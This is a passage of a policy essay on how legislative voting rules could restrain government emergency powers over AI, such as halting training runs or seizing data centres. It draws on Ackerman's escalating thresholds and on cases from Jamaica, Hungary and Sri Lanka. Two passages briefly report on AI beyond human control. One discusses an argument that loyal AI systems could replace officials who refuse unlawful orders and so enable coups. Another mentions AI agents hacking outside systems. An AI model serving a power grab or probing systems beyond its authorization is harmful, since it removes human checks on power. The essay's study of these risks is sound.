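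| EU AI Act | European Commission or national authorities | No general time limit | The authority concerned or the courts | None |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Seven days without approval, 30 days at most before new regulations | Ministers, or both Houses | More than half of those voting in each House |

No known proposal would make an AI emergency power depend on a legislative supermajority. The closest equivalent in the United States is the Senate's filibuster rule, under which most bills need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote. The rule makes an AI emergency law harder to pass and harder to repeal, but has no effect on how the government uses the law while it is in force.

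General emergency rules that require a supermajority could also apply to AI. In an AI crisis, Hungary's government would need the support of two-thirds of the members of parliament present before it could override Acts by decree. Germany's parliament needs two-thirds of the votes cast to declare a state of tension, the stage before a state of defence.

### Why AI emergencies might be harder to check

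A vote restrains a government only if legislators can judge whether the danger is real. In a pandemic, they could look at hospital admissions. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department did not publish its letter, and almost everything known about the reasons was second-hand, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said that other available models behaved in the same way. A security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. A single-source account attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

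Companies withhold evidence too. METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, assessed Anthropic's development work in November 2026 and reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Reason cites this to question how much the public would learn from the outside evaluators Amodei proposes. The government's own rules can also be secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration had not released its framework for frontier models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

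Governments have often justified war powers with intelligence that few legislators could see, so secrecy is not unique to AI. But some of the secrecy around AI seems unnecessary. Hoefer points out that a government centre already tests leading models before release under agreements with the companies. There is no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. With one, legislators could check whether the government had followed its own rules, even if some results stayed classified.

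The danger may also have no obvious end. Hoefer distinguishes two grounds for controlling a model. The first is that the model adds to what an adversary can already do. The second is that it has a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Nearly every leading model has some capability that a government could call sensitive, so the second ground could justify restrictions indefinitely. It is also easier for officials to apply, because they do not need to know what every other model can do.

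The department lifted the June order within three weeks, which is evidence that AI restrictions need not last. But it left no clear test for the next case. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. "Alignment" could mean a repaired safeguard or something much broader. Hungary's government renewed its war emergency for years by stating that conditions had not changed, and a government could say the same about AI as long as models remained capable.

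Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that advanced chips are a practical point of control because they are easy to detect and count, and come from few suppliers. They also warned that badly designed controls could centralise power. The data centres that run AI also run services for newspapers, opposition parties and courts, so an order over a facility could affect far more than one dangerous model. Mayer Brown describes a similar risk in the June order, whose reasoning could, on a broad reading, extend to any company that offers AI services through the cloud. A narrower reading would confine it to models with offensive cyber abilities.

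Governments can regulate AI without regulating hardware. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers limits based on a model's capabilities to limits on computing, because capability limits reward companies for making models safer. An agency with the power to enforce only capability limits could stop a model without taking control of the data center where it runs.

The most serious of these concerns is that AI could replace the people who might refuse an unlawful order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do their work and loyal to one leader would remove that need.

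Recent events support the first half of the argument. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted to lift it within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Judges in Budapest kept a hearing date in February 2026 even though an emergency decree had ordered them to close the case. The second half is a forecast, and no government has yet replaced enough of its officials with AI to test it.

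Narayanan and Kapoor dispute forecasts of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly, and people to keep control of important decisions. They also argue that attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted hands concentrate power and make society less resilient. Slow adoption would give legislatures time to set rules for AI in policing and the army. Their argument is less reassuring if a government wants to replace disloyal officials quickly and is willing to accept mistakes.

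If the forecast is right, it affects every voting rule. A vote to end an emergency takes effect because police, civil servants and judges stop applying the decrees. If automated systems under the government's control went on applying them, the emergency could continue even after the legislature voted to end it.

### The case for acting before a vote

There are good reasons to let an executive act first. Hoefer, who is wary of improvised controls, accepts that no one can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Anyone who obtains a copy of a model can make more copies within hours. A public debate before the government acts could also alert attackers to a weakness. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts slow political institutions with AI, which has gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code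 at major AI companies.

Anthropic's draft bill shows the possible drawbacks of a strict test. Politico noted that none of the incidents reported in summer 2026, in which AI agents hacked or probed outside systems, appeared to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the bill, a court could act before such harm occurred, but only once the risk was imminent, and a dangerous model might spread while the judge heard evidence.

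The June order also shows the risks of acting quickly. Officials settled it "in a whirlwind series of phone calls" with the company, in Politico's words, and a measure aimed at foreign nationals cut off every user. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement by a group of security researchers, accepted that states may regulate companies but asked for a more transparent process. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the order as further evidence that the country needed a more stable regulatory system. Reason went further and treated the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier objections to how the administration used its technology. The reported security flaw is another possible explanation, and outsiders cannot easily tell which mattered more without the letter.

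The need for speed is strongest in the first hours and days. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, long enough for a legislature to meet and vote on them, since Hungary's National Assembly passed the Coronavirus Act in ten days.

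## Which votes on AI emergency powers could restrain a two-thirds party

Suppose a government learns that an AI model in training could help attackers shut down power grids. It declares an emergency, which lets it halt AI training and take over computing facilities for 30 days, and then asks parliament to renew the power for another two months. The governing party holds either 135 of parliament's 199 seats, as Fidesz–KDNP did after the 2022 election, or 141, as Tisza does now. All its members vote for the renewal, and all of the other 64 or 58 members vote against it.

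If the party lacks the votes the rule requires, it could still try to get around the rule by amending it, winning votes from a friendly small party, letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one, or moving the power into ordinary law.

### A fixed two-thirds vote

Both parties have more than the 133 votes needed, so they can renew the power alone. Counting all members instead of only those present leaves them less room for absences, but a party that lost a vote because members were absent could call them back and try again the next day.

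The effect of a two-thirds rule also depends on which decision it applies to. Jamaica's constitution requires two-thirds of all members in each house to extend a state of emergency or to end one early (*Dayton Campbell v The Attorney General of Jamaica*, Supreme Court of Jamaica, 2025). In the example, a two-thirds rule for ending the emergency early would let 67 members keep the power in force until it expired, even if the other 132 wanted to stop it. A simple majority should be enough to end an emergency.

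### Ackerman's escalating threshold

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an essay on how democracies should respond to terrorist attacks, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed that the legislative vote needed to extend an emergency should rise over successive renewals. The government could act alone for a week, or for up to two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Continuing it for another two months would require 60 per cent, the next two months 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

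The table applies the three higher steps to the AI example, counting all 199 members.

| Renewal | Votes needed | Party with 135 seats | Party with 141 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (60%) | 120 | Passes | Passes |
| Second (70%) | 140 | Fails by 5 votes | Passes with 1 vote to spare |
| Third (80%) | 160 | — | Fails by 19 votes |

The smaller party therefore loses the power after 90 days and the larger one after 150. Ackerman's full schedule, which includes a simple-majority stage, would let them keep it for roughly five and seven months.

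If the percentages applied only to members present, a boycott would help the government. The 135-seat party would pass the second renewal if seven opponents stayed away, and the 141-seat party would pass the third if 23 did.

Ackerman expected the rising vote thresholds to affect behaviour well before a vote failed. A government that will soon need its opponents' votes has a reason to use its powers with restraint. Legislators who have already supported an emergency twice can oppose a third extension without seeming indifferent to the danger. But the scheme depends on no party being able to meet the higher thresholds alone. Ackerman wrote that modern societies are "simply too fragmented" to sustain majorities of 80 per cent for long. In European parliaments, where members mostly vote as their leaders tell them, he relied on the larger number of parties to prevent such majorities.

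Ackerman did see the risk of a dominant party in South Africa, the first country to put a version of the idea into its constitution. A simple majority of the National Assembly can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once for up to three months, but every further extension needs 60 per cent of the Assembly. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, 26 more than the 240 required. Ackerman worried that the party could renew an emergency almost indefinitely on party-line votes, and concluded that the scale needed more steps. More steps would stop both parties in the example, but not Nuevas Ideas in El Salvador, which has 90 per cent of the seats.

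A government might also let an emergency expire and declare a new one. To prevent this, Ackerman proposed lowering the threshold only as gradually as it rose. After a failed vote at 80 per cent, a new emergency would need 70 per cent after two months and 60 per cent two months later. This would slow a dominant party but not stop it. The 141-seat party could wait two months, declare a new emergency with its own votes, hold the power for two months and then wait again. If the threshold started rising again each time, the party would have the power about half the time, as would the 135-seat party, one step lower on the scale. For a company whose training run takes several months, repeated two-month halts could be almost as damaging as a permanent one.

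### Votes from outside the governing party

A rule can instead require votes from other parties, however many seats the governing party has. Jamaica's emergency rule has had this effect since the country adopted a new Charter of Fundamental Rights in 2011. Before then, a majority of the lower house could extend an emergency on its own. Now an emergency lapses after 14 days unless two-thirds of all members in each house vote to extend it, for up to three months at a time. The prime minister chooses 13 of the 21 senators and the leader of the opposition chooses the other eight. Two-thirds of the Senate is 14, so the government always needs the vote of at least one opposition senator.

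This rule has stopped a government with a dominant majority. In November 2021, 46 members of Jamaica's 63-seat lower house voted for an extension, four more than necessary, the Jamaica Observer (2021) reported. In the Senate, the government fell one vote short. It failed there again a year later, when senators voted on party lines, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2022). In an earlier parliament, the same party had only 33 votes in the lower house and lost there, Caribbean National Weekly reported. Once the party had won enough lower-house seats, only the rule in the Senate still restrained it.

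Needing one outside vote is a weak restraint, though, since a government may be able to win over a single senator with a personal favour. Requiring the consent of any second party could be nearly as weak. Tisza could choose between Fidesz–KDNP, with 52 seats, and Mi Hazánk, with six, and would presumably go to whichever asked for less.

Thailand requires broader support for constitutional amendments. According to Prachatai English, the final majority must include a third of the Senate and 20 per cent of the members from parties that hold no cabinet post, speakership or deputy speakership. In the AI example, 20 per cent of the opposition would be 13 of 64 members, or 12 of 58. A stricter rule could require a majority of the opposition, which would be 33 of 64 members, or 30 of 58.

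Bangladesh's July Charter, a reform programme that the country's parties agreed in 2025, requires much less. The cabinet would have to approve a state of emergency with the leader of the opposition or a representative present, according to The Daily Star (2025). The opposition would learn of the plan early but could not block it.

A governing party can evade a consent rule by using a friendly party that counts as opposition. If the 135-seat party sent 16 of its members to sit as a separate party without ministers, they would make up exactly 20 per cent of an 80-member opposition. To supply a majority of the opposition, it would have to send 65 members, almost half its own group and one more than the real opposition has.

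In El Salvador, six of the 60 deputies sit outside Nuevas Ideas, and three of those six belong to parties that reliably vote with it. If those parties counted as opposition, their three votes would satisfy a second-party rule and a 20 per cent rule, but would be one short of a majority of the six.

The threshold could also depend on the size of the largest party. The simplest version requires one vote more than that party has seats, which is 136 or 142 in the example. But this is very easy to evade. If one member of the 135-seat party becomes an independent and keeps voting with it, the threshold falls to 135 and the renewal passes. In Hungary's 2022 parliament, the German minority's representative could have supplied the extra vote without anyone leaving the party.

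A stronger version would add a third of all the other seats to the largest party's total:

votes needed = L + (N − L)/3, rounded up

where N is the number of seats in parliament and L is the number held by the largest party. The 135-seat party would need 157 votes, 22 of them from outside, and the 141-seat party would need 161, including 20 from outside. To pass the renewal by splitting, the parties would have to move 32 and 29 members respectively into a new group. No constitution is known to use either version.

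Splitting would be harder if the rule counted members by the list or alliance they ran under at the last election. A party could then split only before an election, and running two rival lists would usually lose seats in a system like Hungary's. However, two friendly parties could avoid most of that loss by dividing the districts between them.

Members outside the government also need to see the evidence, which is a particular problem with AI. Ackerman proposed giving the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, and immediate access to all documents. The opposition would offer three candidates for each chair, and the governing majority would pick one. Before every renewal, the committees would report to the whole legislature, in secret if necessary. In the AI example, such a committee could have its own experts examine the test results behind the halt, then tell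 other members whether the results supported the government's case, without publishing details that might help an attacker.

### Expiry dates and repeated declarations

After losing the Senate vote on 25 November 2022, Jamaica's government let its states of emergency expire on 29 November. A week later it declared new ones covering the same areas. Those expired around 20 December, and the government declared them again on 28 December. It did not ask parliament to extend any of the new declarations.

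In May 2025 the Supreme Court of Jamaica held that the government had circumvented the constitution. It accepted that a new emergency could justify a new declaration, but found no evidence that one had arisen. The court reasoned that if a gap of a few days were enough to allow a new declaration, the rule requiring opposition support would be useless. It declared the proclamations void, along with others going back to 2018. But the judgment came 29 months after the December declarations, long after those emergencies had ended.

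Since May 2021, a disaster declaration by Pennsylvania's governor has expired after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The state explicitly bans the governor from then issuing another based on "the same or substantially similar facts and circumstances" without the legislature's approval, according to Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania Constitution*. This protects a legislature from a governor it disagrees with, but both parties in the AI example control parliament, so they could approve a new declaration themselves. The ban would restrain them only if a new declaration needed the same outside votes as a renewal.

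"Similar facts" would also be hard to define for AI, because developers release new models every few months and a government could describe each one as a new danger. A better test would compare the capability and the facilities involved. If the first emergency concerned attacks on power grids, another model with the same ability would not justify declaring a new emergency.

Sri Lanka once avoided this question by counting days. Welikala (2016) explains in *States of Emergency* that an emergency needed a two-thirds vote to continue once it had lasted 90 consecutive days, or 90 days in total within six months. A government could not reset the count with a new declaration. An AI law could similarly require outside votes after 90 days of emergency in any one year, whatever the reason for each declaration. A government facing a truly new danger would also reach the limit, but it would have a good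 case to put to the opposition.

Poland goes further and sets an absolute limit on how long a state of emergency can last. Its president can declare one for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it only once, for up to 60 more. This would stop both parties in the example from prolonging an emergency beyond the limit, without requiring any opposition votes. Ackerman objected that a real danger may outlast the limit, which would tempt the government to break the law.

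Parliament could also refuse to approve orders in advance. In the Coronavirus Act, it consented to decrees that the government had not yet written. A renewal of the AI power could instead list each order, naming the company, the facility and the training run, and any new order could lapse after 15 days unless Parliament voted to approve it. Both parties would have enough votes to approve the list, so this adds no outside check, but it would give the public and the courts a specific text to examine.

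The table compares the rules, assuming that each counts all members except where it says otherwise.

| Rule for renewing the AI power | Party with 135 seats | Party with 141 seats | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of members present | Renews alone | Renews alone | Party already has the votes |
| Two-thirds of all members | Renews alone | Renews alone | Party already has the votes |
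| Escalating threshold | Loses power after 90 days | Loses power after 150 days | Party can wait and declare again |
| Consent of a second party | Needs one other party | Needs one other party | Friendly small party |
| Consent of 20% of the opposition | Needs 13 of 64 | Needs 12 of 58 | Friendly small party |
| Consent of a majority of the opposition | Needs 33 of 64 | Needs 30 of 58 | Half the opposition can block |
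| Largest party's seats plus a third of the rest | Needs 22 outside votes | Needs 20 outside votes | Party can split |
| Expiry, no new declaration and no advance approval, with renewal by simple majority | Renews alone | Renews alone | Party already has the votes |

### Moving the power into ordinary law

All these rules apply only to a declared emergency, so a government may look for similar powers elsewhere. The New York Review of Books objected that Ackerman's plan would not stop officials from claiming extraordinary powers under other laws. In Sri Lanka in 2001, for example, President Kumaratunga's government had lost its majority, and a hostile parliament let the state of emergency lapse. This ended the ban on the Tamil Tigers, a separatist armed group, but Welikala points out that the government could still ban the group under a permanent anti-terrorism law.

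In the AI example, either party could pass an ordinary Act that let a ministry halt training whenever it saw a serious risk. The government would never need to declare an emergency again, so there would be no more renewal votes. To prevent this, the threshold would have to apply to any Act that granted such powers. An Act allowing ministers to take over computing facilities, for example, would need the same outside votes as a renewal.

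Trinidad and Tobago requires a special majority for laws that restrict constitutional rights. In January 2026, its government tried to replace an expiring state of emergency with a law creating special security zones. Caribbean National Weekly reported that all 15 government senators voted for the bill, while six opposition senators and eight of the nine independents voted against it. This 15–14 majority fell short of the special majority. The attorney general had refused all amendments because the emergency was about to expire, so the government had given up its chance to bargain.

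If every AI safety law needed opposition votes, an earlier parliament's mistakes could become as hard to correct as Hungary's cardinal acts. The requirement could instead apply only to seizures of facilities and general halts to training, so ordinary majorities could still regulate individual products.

### Protecting the rule from amendment

With 133 votes, either party in the example could repeal any of these rules if the constitution were as easy to amend as Hungary's. Sri Lanka's 90-day rule ended this way when the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Tenth Amendment to the Constitution* (1986) repealed the two paragraphs that contained it. The governing United National Party held about five-sixths of the seats at the time. Since then, a simple majority has been able to extend an emergency month by month. Slovakia likewise removed its requirement of a three-fifths vote for an emergency by amendment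 in 2000.

One way to protect the emergency rule is to raise the threshold for amending it. At 80 per cent, an amendment would need 160 votes, which neither party has. The higher threshold must also cover the amendment clause, or the party could first lower the threshold and then change the emergency rule. A fixed 80 per cent threshold would still not stop a party with 90 per cent of the seats, but requiring the same opposition consent for an amendment as for a renewal would.

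Thailand's experience shows why such a rule is contentious. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee proposed letting a majority of all members of both houses, counted together, approve a new constitution. Some senators wanted to also require the votes of a third of the Senate. According to The Star's *House in chaos as Bhumjaithai breaks with People’s Party* (2025), the dispute split two parties that had been cooperating, and the People's Party began collecting signatures for a no-confidence motion. Voters do not directly elect Thailand's senators, so the Senate's veto can block changes that most elected members want.

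In May 2026 the Democrat Party proposed replacing the Senate and opposition conditions with a three-fifths vote of the whole parliament, Thairath Online reported. This would remove a veto that is hard to justify, but also the protection against a dominant party, since three-fifths is only 120 votes in the example.

Another safeguard is to require an election between two votes on a constitutional amendment, as Sweden does. Voters can then remove a party that is weakening the limits on its own power, but the rule helps only if they do. Hungary's governing alliance passed the Ninth Amendment in December 2020 and won 135 seats in the next election, so it could have confirmed the amendment under such a rule. An amendment from its last term would have needed confirmation by the parliament elected in 2026, where its 52 seats are too few to confirm it alone.

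A second chamber can also protect the rule, provided that the same landslide does not fill both chambers. To declare a state of defence, Germany needs a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. In Bangladesh, parties disagree over how to fill a proposed upper house of 100 members. The July Charter would allocate the seats by each party's share of the vote, but the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) prefers to allocate them by each party's share of lower-house seats. Prothom Alo's *Tension over the upper chamber, referendum, and July Charter* points out that the BNP's method would give a party with two-thirds of the lower house two-thirds of the upper house as well.

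Based on its election results, Tisza would have about 55 seats in a 100-seat upper house filled in proportion to votes, 12 short of two-thirds. If parties instead had the same share of seats as in the lower house, Tisza would have 71. But if the upper house decided by a simple majority, Tisza would not need votes from outside the party under either system.

Voters cannot be sure that a winning party will carry out such a reform. About 68 per cent supported Bangladesh's July Charter in a February 2026 referendum, but the BNP, which took office that year, declined to join the council meant to implement it, according to Prokerala's *Bangladesh* (2026). *Parliamentary committee targets December for recommendations on constitutional changes* (2026) reports that in early December a parliamentary committee still aimed to finish its recommendations that month.

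All of these protections also need judges whom the governing party has not chosen alone, because the judges have to decide whether a party is really in opposition or an emergency is really new. In Italy, parliament elects five of the 15 constitutional judges, the president appoints five and senior judges elect five. A two-thirds party could fill only parliament's five places directly, although it might influence five more if it also controlled the choice of president. The judges also need a short deadline, because in the AI example a ruling after 29 months would come long after the companies had lost their training runs.

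Vermeule (2006) argues in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own solution. A similar problem arises here because a party with two-thirds of the seats would have to vote for limits on itself. It might do so if it was unsure of winning the next election, as Hungary's parties were in 1989. An AI emergency rule is therefore easiest to adopt before one party can pass or reject it alone.

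### When a minority blocks the renewal

The main drawback of these rules is that a small minority could stop the response to a real AI emergency. With an 80 per cent threshold, 40 of the 199 members could block a renewal. If the rule required a majority of the opposition, 32 members could block the 135-seat party and 29 could block the 141-seat party. The dangerous training run could resume the morning after a failed renewal. Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, made a similar complaint in 2022. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Holness questions Opposition's motives for blocking SOE extension* (2022) reports that he accused the opposition of blocking a measure that would save lives and asked whether it hoped to gain from crime. The Jamaica Observer's *TAVARES-FINSON... angered by Opposition vote on SOEs* reports that the president of the Senate had already attacked the rule itself after the 2021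 vote. Even a short disaster can need a long response. Before Pennsylvania adopted its 21-day limit, the head of its emergency agency warned that recovery could take months or years (WITF's *As primary nears, Wolf administration campaigns against emergency powers ballot questions* (2021)).

But the minority may be right to refuse. Jamaica's opposition leader, Mark Golding, called the emergencies a failed strategy and said that criminals moved to other parts of the island, Our Today reported. The Supreme Court of Jamaica examined the police evidence and found no consistent link between emergencies and less crime, although the government could point to a week with only 12 murders, the lowest weekly figure in some time. The parish of St James had been under repeated emergencies since 2018 and still recorded more murders than any other police division in 2023.

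Opposition parties also have reasons to support a government when the danger is plain, as they did in Spain in March 2020 and in Hungary that November. Their support is less certain when the only evidence of a threat is in secret test results, so their access to that evidence matters as much as the vote threshold.

The law can also limit the damage if a vote fails. Parliament could allow a simple majority to extend the power once, for 14 days, while the parties negotiated. The law could set different rules for halting one training run and for taking over a data centre, which affects many other users. After the 30 days, the government could ask a court to continue a halt on a named model, but any seizure of facilities would still need opposition votes. If the renewal in the example failed, the owners would get their data centres back, but the dangerous training run would stay suspended until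 the court ruled.
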